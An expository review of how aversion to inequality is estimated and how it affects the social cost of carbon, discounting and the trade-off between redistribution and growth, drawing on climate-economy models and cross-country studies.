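*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2014 survey of economists who had published on discounting. Of the 197 who responded, 173 gave a value for η. Their answers ranged from 0 to 5, with a mean of 1.35 and a median of 1. In the two-group society, a unit for the poor group is worth 4 times a unit for the rich group at the median value of η, and 1,024 times at the highest.

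The survey did not ask for separate values of η within and between generations. Drupp and colleagues think most respondents had differences over time in mind, so the answers only weakly support using the same number as a distributional weight. The experts did not rely on their η much even for discounting. Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own values into the Ramsey rule and got an average rate of 3.5%, but the experts recommended 2.3% on average. Experts who chose a higher η did not recommend significantly higher discount rates.

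Nesje and colleagues asked 29 philosophers the same questions as the economists, expecting the philosophers to choose a higher η. The mean was 1.4 in both groups, and the median was 1.3 for philosophers and 1 for economists. This agreement is weak evidence, because only 15 philosophers gave any numbers and some questions received as few as 10 answers. In written comments, some economists questioned whether one value of η suits every context.

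Tax schedules provide evidence from what governments do. The usual method assumes that a government designs income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing. For someone whose income is Y and whose tax is T, u(Y) − u(Y − T) is then the same at every income. With the usual wellbeing function, this implies

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

Tax rates of 20% on someone's whole income and 30% on their next pound imply an η of 1.6. Drupp and colleagues cite Groom and Maddison, who argue for a range of 1.5 to 2 for the United Kingdom, based on actual choices by people and governments.

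The tax method's estimates of η depend heavily on the assumption of equal sacrifice. Under that assumption, a flat tax gives an η of exactly 1, whatever its rate and however much the government cares about equality. Real tax schedules also reflect lobbying, the need for revenue and concern about discouraging work.

Tax schedules also cover only people who live under the same government. Suppose a government sends no money to foreigners who consume a quarter as much as its own citizens. It might have an η of zero across borders, or it might have an η of 2 and count foreigners' wellbeing at no more than a sixteenth of its citizens'. An economist who observes only the government's behaviour cannot tell low aversion to inequality from partiality towards citizens, because both lead it to send nothing.

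### From people's answers to a planner's duty

Venmans and Groom accept that majority support does not make a principle right. They defend surveys with Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people test general principles against their judgements about particular cases and revise either until the two fit. On this view, the students' answers and the Ramsey rule are each a reason to reconsider the other.

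Some of the answers look like poor guides to policy. The students' pure time preference was 0.7 percentage points higher for a project that opened a forest than for one that closed it. A planner would need a moral reason to discount small gains faster than small losses, and the fact that people do so is not a moral reason. A planner would also need a moral reason to use separate values of η within and between generations. Responsibility for harm might be one, but a habit of thinking differently about distant people might not be.

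The left-wing voters' answers may not require a second η either. Someone who wants strong support for today's poor and a healthy environment in the future might favour a high η together with a limit on environmental damage. The experiment did not offer that option, and in the closure tasks the students could express concern for the future only by choosing to close forest now instead of later.

Surveys are more useful for the factual part of η, how quickly extra consumption loses its benefit, though even there Kimball and colleagues regard the choice of questions as partly philosophical. For the ethical part, the choice of respondents matters. Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of experts may under-represent developing countries, whose citizens have the most to gain from a high aversion to inequality across borders.

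## What climate-economy models show when inequality is included

Including inequality in climate models cuts the social cost of carbon by a third in some results and quadruples it in others. Much of the disagreement comes from what economists assume about who will bear the damage from warming and who will pay to prevent it.

### A formula for the social cost of carbon

Van der Ploeg and colleagues reduce the calculation to one formula. With η_w for aversion to inequality within generations and η_b for aversion between them, it is

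social cost of carbon = (χ × ξ × C) / (δ + (η_b − 1) × g − η_b × η_w × h)

The numerator is the harm that one more tonne of carbon does in a year at today's level of consumption. C is the world's total consumption, about $130 trillion in 2020. ξ is the warming per trillion tonnes of carbon emitted, 1.8°C, and χ is the share of consumption lost per degree of warming, 3.45%. Multiplying the three gives about $8 a year for a tonne of carbon, or $2.20 for a tonne of carbon dioxide. The warming lasts, so the harm recurs every year, and it grows with the economy.

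The denominator turns this stream of harm into a present value. It is the discount rate minus g, the growth rate of average consumption, because the harm also grows at that rate. The last term accounts for inequality through h, the growth of mean consumption minus the growth of median consumption. When inequality falls, h is negative, which makes the denominator larger and the social cost of carbon smaller.

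Van der Ploeg and colleagues then allow for uncertain growth, including a 3.5% chance each year of a disaster that destroys 8.7% of consumption on average. They set δ at 1.22%, η_b at 1.5, η_w at 1 and growth at 2%. If inequality stays constant, the denominator is 2.2% without risk, which gives $99 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and 1.75% with risk, which gives $125. The table shows how changes in inequality affect the results when risk is included.

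| Global inequality this century | h | Bottom of the fraction | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1.75% | $125 |
| Falls slowly (SSP2) | −0.63% | 2.7% | $81 |
| Falls faster (SSP5) | −0.93% | 3.1% | $70 |
| Rises (SSP4) | 0.48% | 1.0% | $213 |

They prefer $81 because SSP2 continues the fall in inequality of the past thirty years. That fall has nearly stopped, so $81 is better read as the result for one scenario. Rising inequality also raises the figure much more than falling inequality lowers it. A planner who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of SSP4, and otherwise expects SSP2, gets an average of $125, the same as a planner who ignores inequality.

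The estimates also depend on other assumptions. The SSP2 estimate is $99 at η_w = 0.5 and $69 at η_w = 1.5. If damage did not grow with the economy, the estimates would be $219 for constant inequality, $113 for falling inequality and $784 for rising inequality. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Intragenerational Inequality under Economic Uncertainty* (van der Ploeg, Emmerling and Groom, 2022), the effect was smaller, a drop from $85 to $70.

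### Who bears the damage and who pays

The $81 does not correspond to any way of sharing the damage or the cost of emission cuts. If everyone bears an equal amount of each, van der Ploeg and colleagues get $66 in SSP2. The table shows other cases, calculated with the same welfare function and figures.

| Who bears the damage | Who pays for emission cuts | Constant inequality | SSP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
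| In proportion to consumption | In proportion to consumption | $125 | $106 |
| Equally per head | Equally per head | $125 | $66 |
| Equally per head | In proportion to consumption | $376 | $198 |
| In proportion to consumption | Equally per head | $42 | $35 |

Convergence lowers the social cost of carbon in every row, but the differences between rows are larger. With today's world distribution and η_w = 1, a loss split equally among people does three times as much harm as the same total loss split in proportion to consumption. That factor cancels if people share damage and costs in the same way, but otherwise it can outweigh the effect of convergence, which is why the $198 estimate is well above the $125 for a planner who ignores inequality.

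### Damage that falls on the poor

Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, were the first to study this in a full climate-economy model. They divided the population of each of RICE's twelve regions into fifths by income and called the resulting model NICE. They then varied the income elasticity of damage, which is the percentage by which a person's loss rises when income is 1% higher.

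Suppose warming reduces the two-group society's consumption by 5%, or by 2.5 for each pair of one poor and one rich person. The last column compares the harm to wellbeing at η = 2.

| Income elasticity of damage | Poor person's loss | Rich person's loss | Harm to wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (5%) | 2 (5%) | 1 |
| 0 | 1.25 (12.5%) | 1.25 (3.1%) | 2.3 |
| −1 | 2 (20%) | 0.5 (1.3%) | 3.8 |

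Dennig and colleagues used Nordhaus's values, δ = 1.5% and η = 2, and required one carbon price for the whole world. With an elasticity of 1, the best price is almost the same as in RICE. With an elasticity of 0 it is considerably higher, and with −1 it is close to the price RICE gives with Stern's values, δ = 0.1% and η = 1.

The carbon price rises so much because some people end up poorer than their ancestors. With an elasticity of −1, the poorest fifth of Africans gain nothing from a century of economic growth, even if governments adopt the carbon price that is optimal in RICE. This does not show up in RICE because average consumption in Africa keeps rising.

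Dividing regions into rich and poor makes little difference by itself. *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* reports that the optimal policy is nearly the same in NICE and RICE when both damage and mitigation costs are proportional to consumption. The income elasticity of damage therefore determines the result, but there is little evidence about its value. Dennig and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.4 for tropical storms, and the damage figures that Bothe and colleagues used for inequality within countries imply about 0.64. The comparison with Stern depends on an elasticity of −1, which means that a person with a quarter of another's income loses four times as much money. This may happen with some kinds of damage but is an extreme assumption for all of them.

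Governments could also compensate the people who lose most, but Dennig and colleagues tested a general tax instead. With an elasticity of 0, every region would need a flat 65% consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, to bring the best carbon price back to the level in RICE. They assumed that the tax would not reduce output.

Kornek, Klenert and colleagues (2021), in *The social cost of carbon and inequality*, find that compensation aimed at climate losses works much better. They give each region of NICE its own carbon price and consider governments that keep everyone's share of national consumption constant. Every household then loses the same percentage, so if wellbeing is logarithmic in consumption (η = 1), inequality within countries has no effect on the carbon price. At η = 1.5, inequality raises the price by about 20% in Japan, where incomes are most equal, and lowers it by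 about 20% in Africa, where they are least equal. At η = 2, the changes are about 40%.

If governments do not compensate anyone and each person in a region loses the same amount, the effect is far larger. The carbon price for India and China in 2035 more than doubles at η = 1.5 and more than quadruples at η = 2. Emission cuts in one country protect people in all countries, so one government's failure to compensate its poor tends to raise the right carbon price everywhere.

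This makes compensation an alternative to a high carbon price, but Kornek and colleagues assume that governments can pay the right households at no cost. Many governments lack the means to do this, and later governments may not keep to the plan.

### Whose money measures the harm

When each region has its own price, an estimate must specify which region's money it uses. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Emmerling 2016; journal version 2019) separates η_w from η_b in both RICE and FUND. With a single η, a higher value discounts the future more but also gives more weight to losses in poor regions, so in RICE the social cost of carbon first falls and then rises as η increases. Separating the two aversions removes this ambiguity.

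They kept η_b at 1.5 and δ at 1.5% and raised η_w from 0 to 0.7, Tol's estimate from rich countries' aid spending. In US dollars, the social cost of carbon rose from $15.7 to $41.2 in RICE and from $3.0 to $7.6 in FUND.

Most of this increase comes from expressing the figure in an average American's dollars. At η_w = 0.7, a dollar is worth 2.4 times as much to someone with the world's average income as to an average American. The $41.2 from RICE is therefore equivalent to about $17 for a person with the world's average income, hardly more than the unweighted $15.7, and about $6 for an average African. So the weights justify much higher spending on emission cuts by Americans, but not a world carbon price of $41. Lang's results fit this, since equal weights raised the American carbon price far more than they raised a single world price.

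Adding differences between countries within each region changed the estimates only slightly, to $39.5 and $7.0. In Anthoff and Emmerling's formula, inequality within a region, apart from its effect on growth, raises the estimate if the income elasticity of damage is below (1 + η_w)/2 and lowers it if the elasticity is higher. The change was small because they assumed an elasticity of 1, which is close to the threshold of 0.85 at η_w = 0.7. At η_w = 2 the threshold would be 1.5, so the same inequality would raise the estimate.

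Such results have already affected policy. *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, by Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, points to their use in high-stakes decisions, and Anthoff and Emmerling mention that the British government used an equity-weighted social cost of carbon in the early 2000s.

### Inequality that remains under the best policy

A higher carbon price does not necessarily protect the poor from most of the damage. *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* (Gazzotti, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of RICE with 57 regions. In this model, warming slows economic growth, so a hot year leaves a country permanently poorer. Hot countries suffer most because they are already well above the temperature at which economies grow fastest.

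If all governments cooperate, the best policy limits warming to 1.8°C in 2100, but warming reaches 3°C if each country considers only its own losses. Even with full cooperation, the ratio of the top tenth's income to the bottom tenth's in 2100 is on average 117% higher than it would be without climate change. In SSP1, the scenario in which poor countries catch up most fully, the ratio falls from 15.9 in 2020 to about 3.3, compared with 1.6 without climate change. If cooperation begins only in 2030, the average increase is 148% instead of 117%.

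Raising η_w does little to reduce this inequality, because it shifts emission cuts from poor countries to rich ones but has little effect on total emissions, and therefore on damage. Past emissions and those of the next few decades cause much of the harm, and even rapid cuts do not visibly lower temperatures until about 2050. A planner who wants to reduce the inequality needs other policies as well, such as help with adaptation or direct compensation.

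The size of the effect depends on estimates of climate damage based on historical weather, which Gazzotti and colleagues warn may be a poor guide to how economies respond over a century. If the estimates are roughly right, they also cast doubt on the convergence that van der Ploeg and colleagues rely on, because SSP2 leaves out climate damage. If damage cancelled half the fall in inequality in SSP2, their formula would give a social cost of carbon of $99 instead of $81.

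### Costs now and damage later

Emission cuts can also hurt the poor, and the costs come early, before poor countries have had time to grow. Dennig and colleagues accept that the best carbon price would be lower if poor households paid more than their share of these costs, as they might if they spend a large part of their budget on energy.

Taconet, Guivarch and Méjean (2019), in *Climate change mitigation under socioeconomic uncertainty*, compare these early costs with later damage. They combine the five SSPs with mitigation costs from four models and several estimates of damage to find which of five emission targets, or no policy, gives the highest welfare. They calculate welfare first with each country's own consumption and then with the world average. Using each country's own consumption leads to the same target or a stricter one in every case, including at a δ of 3%. The unequal effects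 of damage therefore outweigh those of mitigation, even though the damage comes later and affects people who are richer on average.

The difference is largest in SSP3 and SSP4, where many countries stay poor. It mostly disappears with RICE's damage estimates, which vary less between rich and poor countries. Convergence can also reduce the damage itself. In one version, countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer, and the best policy in SSP1 and SSP5 is then to do nothing.

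A higher η favours weaker targets when damage is low, because it protects today's poor from mitigation costs. When damage is severe, the effect depends on convergence. A higher η favours stricter targets in SSP3 and SSP4 and weaker ones in SSP1 and SSP5. The paper's introduction states this the wrong way round, but its results and conclusion are consistent with each other.

Taconet and colleagues divide mitigation costs within each of five large regions in proportion to income and leave out inequality within countries. Their result therefore does not cover how higher fuel prices affect poor households, which is the most likely way for mitigation to be unfair.

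Letting poor countries cut emissions more slowly can reduce the early burden. *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development* (Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues, 2021) compares this with cutting emissions wherever it is cheapest. In two climate-economy models, maximising total wellbeing leads to a lower peak temperature than least-cost cuts do, because global mitigation then does less harm to human development.

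### Returning carbon revenue equally per head

A government can also protect poor households by returning the revenue from a carbon tax. Suppose the tax takes 4% of the poor group's consumption and 3% of the rich group's, so a poor person pays 0.4 and a rich person pays 1.2. If the government returns the revenue equally, each receives 0.8, so the poor person gains 0.4 and the rich person loses 0.4. Cutting emissions also has real costs that no refund can cover. If these take another 1% of everyone's consumption, the poor person still gains 0.3 and the rich person loses 0.8. With η = 2, the poor person's gain adds about six times as much welfare as the rich person's loss removes, before counting any benefit from slower warming.

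In *Climate action with revenue recycling has benefits for poverty, inequality and well-being*, Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues use the NICE model to study what changes when the revenue from climate policy is returned to households. They argue that earlier models left out such refunds and therefore usually implied that early climate action comes at some cost to the poor. With refunds, early emission cuts no longer have to help the future poor at the expense of today's poor.

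The refund cannot replace a permanent system of support, because carbon revenue shrinks as emissions fall. The benefit to the poor also comes from the transfer, which a government could fund with another tax. If a model allows redistribution only through carbon revenue, the best carbon price may be high partly because the planner has no better way to help the poor. Kornek and colleagues avoid this problem in their main analysis, where the best carbon tax would be zero if warming did no damage.

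It is uncertain whether voters would accept equal refunds. *A multi-model assessment of inequality and climate change* describes the evidence on public support for redistribution as mixed. However, more than 1,700 economists have signed a European statement on carbon pricing, and the European Union has set up a Social Climate Fund to spend some of its carbon revenue.

### Comparison with a change in δ

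Van der Ploeg and colleagues' formula adds δ and the inequality term together, so the two are easy to compare. Anthoff and Emmerling's estimates allow a similar comparison, in which δ falls from 1.5% to 0.1%, roughly from Nordhaus's value to Stern's.

| Source | Change in how inequality enters | Effect on the social cost of carbon | Change in δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Ploeg and colleagues | Inequality falls as in SSP2 | −35% | Same effect as raising δ by 0.95 points |
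| Van der Ploeg and colleagues | Inequality rises as in SSP4 | +70% | Same effect as lowering δ by 0.72 points |
| Anthoff and Emmerling, RICE | η_w rises from 0 to 0.7, in American money | × 2.6 | × 4.0 if δ falls to 0.1% |
| Anthoff and Emmerling, FUND | η_w rises from 0 to 0.7, in American money | × 2.5 | × 5.2 if δ falls to 0.1% |

Changes in inequality over time and weights on poor regions usually matter less than the disagreement about δ, though not by much. Damage that falls mainly on poor people who receive no compensation can matter as much, as Dennig and colleagues' comparison of Nordhaus and Stern illustrates. Better data on who loses from warming could narrow the range of results here, but it could not settle how much a planner should discount later wellbeing.

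A change in δ has these effects only if η_b stays the same. Van der Ploeg and colleagues also try a δ of 2.1% with an η_b of two-thirds, which fits market interest rates equally well. With constant inequality, the social cost of carbon is still $125, but in SSP2 it is $101 instead of $81 because the lower η_b weakens the adjustment for convergence. So economists who agree on the market discount rate can still disagree about how much inequality should change the carbon price.

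### What the models hold fixed

These studies vary the distribution of damage in detail but take most of the economy as given. In NICE, every region saves 25.8% of its output in every decade. That rate is optimal for savers with logarithmic wellbeing (an η of 1) and a δ of 1.5%, but the model's planner has an η of 2. Van der Ploeg and colleagues leave out saving and capital. Gazzotti and colleagues also fix saving, but when they let the model optimise it as a check, emissions and warming were slightly lower and the results for inequality were the same or worse.

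A model that fixes saving in advance cannot show whether a transfer from rich to poor changes how much people invest. In Africa, the flat tax that Dennig and colleagues tested would move about 31% of consumption from the richest fifth to everyone else, yet in the model the region saves and produces exactly as much as before.

Convergence between countries is also an input to the models, taken either from the SSPs or from assumptions about productivity. Climate damage can slow convergence in some models, but no policy in these studies speeds it up by building schools or moving capital to poor countries. Within each region, NICE holds the share of income that each fifth of the population receives before damage constant over time. If the poorest fifth loses half its consumption in one decade, it starts the next with its old share of income, as if nobody had sold land or taken children out of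 school to get by. The model therefore probably understates the lasting harm to the poor.

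## What early equalisation costs later, and who objects to it

Climate models that fix saving in advance assume that a transfer from rich to poor leaves later generations no worse off. It could leave them much worse off if the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor do. *Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth* (Ostry, Berg and Tsangarides, 2014) traces this argument to the economist Nicholas Kaldor.

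### Saving and the leaky bucket

Suppose the rich group in the two-group society saves 30% of any extra income and the poor group saves 10%. If one unit of income moves from rich to poor, the rich invest 0.3 less and the poor invest 0.1 more, so total investment falls by 0.2. At a 5% return, the 0.2 would have grown to 0.9 by year 30, which is worth 0.27 today when discounted at the Ramsey rate of 4%. But people consume the 0.2 now, so a planner who ignored distribution would subtract it from the 0.27 and put the net cost at only 0.07.

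A planner with η = 2 gives the poor group's consumption a weight of 6.25 and the rich group's a weight of 0.39. The poor consume 0.9 more and the rich 0.7 less, so the net gain is more than 5, about twenty times the value of the lost growth. Even if the poor group bore the whole loss in year 30, it would cancel less than a third of the gain.

The result is less secure at low discount rates. Suppose a planner kept these weights but discounted at Stern's 1.4%, and the 0.2 would otherwise have earned 5% a year for a century. The lost growth would then be worth 7.3 today, more than the transfer gains. Concern for the distant future can therefore be a reason to equalise more slowly.

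Transfers also waste money. In 1975 the American economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money in a leaky bucket, because taxes and subsidies weaken the incentive to work and invest. At η = 2, a unit is worth sixteen times as much to the poor group as to the rich group, so a transfer could lose almost 94% of its value and still raise welfare. Allowing for the lost growth reduces this limit to 88%.

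These limits apply only to the first units moved. As the gap narrows, each further unit does less good, so a planner who can redistribute only with a leaky bucket should stop short of full equality. If the bucket always loses a fifth, the planner should stop when the rich consume about 12% more than the poor.

*Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (dos Santos, 2026) simulates slower growth and leakage together. People's wealth rises and falls at random, and the government taxes it and shares out the revenue equally. With any aversion to inequality, the best tax rate is above zero. The simulation also suggests that very high taxes can increase inequality, but only if taxes do enormous damage to growth. In the main example, the economy shrinks at any tax rate above about 4%. Inequality begins to rise only above 56%, and at that rate the economy loses more than 60%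 of its wealth every period. Dos Santos says high taxes can increase inequality once each percentage point of tax lowers growth by 0.37 points, but the equation for the turning point gives a threshold of 1.05 points.

### When the poor have better investments

Equalisation can also raise investment. *Redistribution, inequality, and growth* (Berg, Ostry and colleagues, 2018) summarises Oded Galor and Joseph Zeira's 1993 argument that education has a fixed cost and poor families often cannot borrow to pay it, so they miss investments that would have paid off well.

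In the savings example, the 0.3 that the rich no longer invest would have grown to 1.34 by year 30. The poor group's extra investment of 0.1 grows to the same amount if it earns 8.7% a year. If it earns 10%, it grows to 2.0, and the transfer makes the society richer even though the poor invest only a third as much of it as the rich would have. If the poor invested half of the transfer, they would need a return of only 3.3% to match the 1.34.

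Fixed costs also make timing matter. Suppose a course costs 3 and a child has to take it by the age of sixteen. A single payment of 3 covers it, but 0.3 a year for ten years may come too late. This is a strong reason for early transfers, but only to households with such an investment to make. In other cases, growth in the poor group requires sacrifice, as in the two-country maximin model.

### What country comparisons find

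Duflo (2011), in *Balancing Growth with Equity*, points out that a trade-off between growth and equity can arise in several ways. The distribution of wealth may affect growth, but a policy that favours equity may also slow growth directly. So even if more equal countries grow faster, a policy of equalisation might not raise growth.

Ostry and colleagues tried to separate the effect of inequality on growth from the effect of redistribution. They measured redistribution as the difference between inequality before and after taxes and transfers. Using 828 observations from countries at all levels of income, they related growth over five-year periods to a country's initial income, its inequality after taxes and its redistribution. They report that growth is 0.5 percentage points a year lower when the Gini index is 42 rather than 37, though their coefficient implies 0.7. Redistribution itself had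 almost no effect, so they concluded that equalising through taxes and transfers had on average been good for growth.

Ostry and colleagues estimate that redistribution has an effect on growth close to zero, but the estimate is very imprecise. For every ten Gini points of redistribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 percentage points less growth a year to 1.0 more. They acknowledge that the data may be too limited to show an effect in either direction.

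Berg and colleagues, who include all three of these economists, reached similar conclusions in 2018. The only sign of harm they found was that very large redistribution may shorten periods of growth. They also found preliminary evidence that inequality slows growth by reducing education, shortening lives and raising fertility, which fits Galor and Zeira's argument.

Jäntti, Pirttilä and Rönkkö (2020), in *Redistribution, inequality, and growth revisited*, cast serious doubt on the data used in both studies. The database fills gaps with estimates from other years and other countries. It shows redistribution in Malawi falling from 24 Gini points in 1980 to 1 in 2005, which implausibly implies that a very poor country once had a large welfare state. When Jäntti and colleagues kept only real observations, 143 of the 828 remained, of which three were African and 93 were European.

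With the real data, the basic estimate of inequality's effect on growth hardly changed, but the smaller sample made it too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Redistribution was associated with significantly slower growth in two of the four main versions of the analysis, though Jäntti and colleagues advise against interpreting this too strongly. Their work therefore removes much of the evidence that redistribution is harmless, but doesn't establish that it does harm.

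The speed at which inequality changes may matter as well as its level. Banerjee and Duflo (2003), in *Inequality and Growth*, found that growth was slower after inequality changed in either direction. If the change caused the slowdown, a planner would have a reason to equalise gradually. But Banerjee and Duflo caution that the pattern could come from errors in measuring inequality. In the working-paper version (Banerjee and Duflo, 2000), they add that the pattern is enough to explain why earlier studies of the level of inequality disagreed so much.

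Studies still disagree about how inequality affects growth. In *Income Inequality and Economic Growth*, Capretti and Tonni (2026) combined 531 estimates from 33 articles and found that inequality slightly reduces growth on average. Averages for single studies range from 0.2 percentage points less growth a year for each extra Gini point to 0.7 percentage points more. Comparisons between countries tend to find harm, while methods that follow the same countries over time tend to give more positive results. Capretti and Tonni also found that the harm is weaker or even reversed in rich countries, whereas Ostry and colleagues found it stronger there.

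None of these studies covers a change close to the plan in the two-group example, which takes the Gini index from 30 to zero within twenty or fifty years. Ostry and colleagues' coefficient would imply that a fall that large adds more than four percentage points to annual growth, which is not credible. A planner can reasonably conclude from the studies that moderate redistribution does not usually ruin growth, but not that rapid and complete equalisation would not harm it.

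If equalisation does change growth, it also changes the Ramsey rate.

### How the discount rate affects inequality

The choice of discount rate can also influence how unequal a society becomes. Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and Social Discounting*, study families in which parents care about their children. A parent's welfare is u(c₀) + β × u(c₁), where c₀ is the parent's consumption, c₁ is the child's and β is the weight the parent gives to the child's wellbeing. If the planner counts only the parent's welfare, the child matters only through β. If the planner also counts the child directly, with weight α, the total is

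W = u(c₀) + (β + α) × u(c₁)

The planner therefore discounts the child's wellbeing less than the parent does.

In an earlier version, *Inequality, Social Discounting and Progressive Estate Taxation* (2006), they illustrate the consequences with two groups of families that share a fixed total of consumption. The planner has promised one group a higher level of welfare, as its first generation judges it. Let B be the planner's discount factor, β + α. With logarithmic wellbeing, and if only the promise to the favoured group requires extra weight, the ratio of the groups' consumption after t generations is

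favoured group / other group = 1 + λ × (β / B)^t

where λ depends on the size of the promise. If B equals β, the ratio never changes and the advantage lasts forever. If B is larger, the groups converge.

Suppose the groups start at 40 and 10, so that λ = 3, and parents use a discount factor β of 0.5, which is a rate of 2.3% a year over a thirty-year generation. If the planner uses 0.6, or 1.7% a year, the groups consume 34 and 16 after five generations and 30 and 20 after ten. The groups converge, but far too slowly to replace a plan for equality. If the planner used 0.9, the favoured group would be only 16% ahead after five generations.

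The full model adds luck and private information. The planner cannot observe people's needs, so it has to give them incentives to report those needs truthfully. If the planner gives weight only to the first generation, the most efficient incentives are permanent gains and losses that children inherit in full. These accumulate until almost everyone's consumption approaches zero and a vanishing minority has nearly everything. If the planner also gives later generations direct weight, however little, the effects of luck fade over the generations and inequality stays within limits. Farhi and Werning show that a government can achieve this with an estate tax that is higher for more fortunate parents.

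In this model, a lower discount rate helps both future generations and the descendants of the unlucky. But total consumption is fixed, so the planner never has to ask today's poor to save for a richer future. That sacrifice is the main reason equality within generations conflicts with equality between them elsewhere.

Eden finds the opposite effect on inequality between age groups. People discount their own old age, so everyone who has yet to grow old gains in lifetime wellbeing if society moves consumption from later life to youth. The only losers are those who are already old. For a planner who counts all generations equally, their loss is small beside the gains of everyone who comes after. With logarithmic wellbeing, the best ratio between ages 80 and 20 is

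consumption at 80 / consumption at 20 = ((1 + planner's δ) / (1 + people's own δ))^60

If people's own rate is 4% and the planner's is zero, an 80-year-old should consume a tenth as much as a 20-year-old.

A planner who respects people's choices about their own lives cannot avoid this by using a different welfare function. If the market interest rate is 6% and the social discount rate over sixty years is 1.5%, giving $6 to a 20-year-old must be better than giving $100 to an 80-year-old. The planner can treat today's old people equally by applying the 1.5% only as an average over 120 years, but sixty years from now, giving 36 cents to a 20-year-old must then be better than giving $100 to an 80-year-old.

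These figures depend heavily on the 6% interest rate. At 2%, the rate that American guidance took from government bonds in 2023, the $6 becomes $74. At the higher interest rate, though, a low discount rate comes at the expense of older people today. In a version of the model where society has to build up capital, Eden calculates that the best policy would halve the consumption of today's 70-year-olds and raise that of 20-year-olds by 40%.

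### Who loses in which decade

The table compares two plans for the two-group society. Each plan raises the poor group's share of consumption by a constant amount each year until the groups are equal, in year 20 under one plan and year 50 under the other. Average consumption grows at 2% throughout, so the table leaves out any effect of equalisation on growth. Each cell gives the poor group's consumption and then the rich group's.

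| Year | No plan | Equality by year 20 | Equality by year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 40 | 10 and 40 | 10 and 40 |
| 10 | 12.2 and 48.9 | 21.4 and 39.7 | 15.9 and 45.2 |
| 20 | 14.9 and 59.7 | 37.3 and 37.3 | 23.9 and 50.7 |
| 30 | 18.2 and 72.9 | 45.6 and 45.6 | 34.6 and 56.5 |
| 40 | 22.3 and 89.0 | 55.6 and 55.6 | 49.0 and 62.3 |
| 50 | 27.2 and 108.7 | 68 and 68 | 68 and 68 |

Under both plans, the rich group is worse off in every decade than it would be with no plan. Its consumption never falls under the slower plan, but under the faster one it is below today's level from about year 7 to year 23, when the plan is most likely to meet resistance.

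Slower equalisation also makes some people worse off. In year 20, the poor group consumes 23.9 instead of 37.3. Poor people who die before year 50 never reach equality, and those who are already old gain very little.

If early equalisation slows growth, people born later also lose. Suppose it lowers growth by a fixed amount for twenty years, after which growth returns to 2% but incomes never catch up. With η = 2 and δ = 0, the faster plan still produces more wellbeing over all future years if the slowdown is less than about 0.4 percentage points a year. With η = 1 and δ = 1%, the limit is only 0.1 points, because the losses of richer people in the future count for more. The country comparisons are much too imprecise to show whether a real plan would stay within either limit.

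### Plans designed so that nobody loses

Some economists would avoid the conflict by having later generations pay for what benefits them. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, and the economist Duncan Foley propose this for climate policy in *A World Climate Bank* (2016). Governments would borrow to pay for emission cuts, so people alive today would not have to consume less. Later generations would inherit more debt and less ordinary capital, but a better climate.

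Suppose an emission cut costs 100 today and is worth 2,000 to people in year 50. If the government borrows the 100 at 5%, compounded continuously, the debt grows to 1,218 by then. Those people can repay it and still be 782 better off. If the benefit were only 1,000, repayment would leave them worse off. A plan that leaves no one worse off therefore needs no agreement about δ or η, but the project has to earn more than the interest rate, which rules out projects that pass only at a low ethical discount rate.

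In *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (2021), Laurence Kotlikoff and co-authors used a model with overlapping generations to calculate the effects of combining a carbon tax with transfers between generations. With a tax that starts at $30 a ton, everyone gains the equivalent of about 0.7% of consumption. To share the gains this evenly, governments have to take up to about 8% of lifetime consumption from some future generations and give early ones up to about 1%. The tax alone leaves some people alive today worse off.

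Borrowing can pay for equalisation in the same way only when the money goes into good investments. If a poor family borrows one unit at 5% for schooling that earns 10%, it has 20 units after thirty years. It repays 4.5 and keeps the rest, and the lender loses nothing. But if the family spends the unit on food, nothing is left to repay the debt, so somebody has to lose. Most of the equalisation in the table is of the second kind, because it moves consumption directly from one group to the other.

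### Whether objections should change the rate

Rich groups may object less than their losses suggest. Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, surveyed people about a worldwide limit on emissions, with the revenue shared equally among everyone on Earth. About three-quarters of Europeans and just over half of Americans supported it after learning that the typical person in their country would lose money. But the sums were far smaller than those in the table, and the richest people may not share the general population's support. People may also vote differently once they have to pay.

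Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi treat the dissatisfaction of groups that consume more as a problem for the planner's discount rate. Raising δ would be a bad response, because it would weaken the case for projects such as sea walls without returning any money to the rich group. Slower transfers address the complaint directly, but they leave today's poor worse off by an amount the planner can calculate.

The planner does have a reason to slow down if opposition could end the plan. Suppose the slower plan is certain to survive, but voters might scrap the faster one at the outset and leave no plan in place. With η = 2, δ = 0 and no effect on growth, a 14% chance of this would cancel the faster plan's whole advantage. Like any other chance of failure, this risk also lowers the equal-shares discount rate.

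The planner should not give objections weight merely because influential people make them. Poor people who are already old have the strongest reason to object to a slower plan, and they may be the least able to block it. The planner could pay them first and let younger members of the poor group catch up over fifty years. This would cost the rich group much less than equality for everyone by year 20, and it would not require changing the discount rate.
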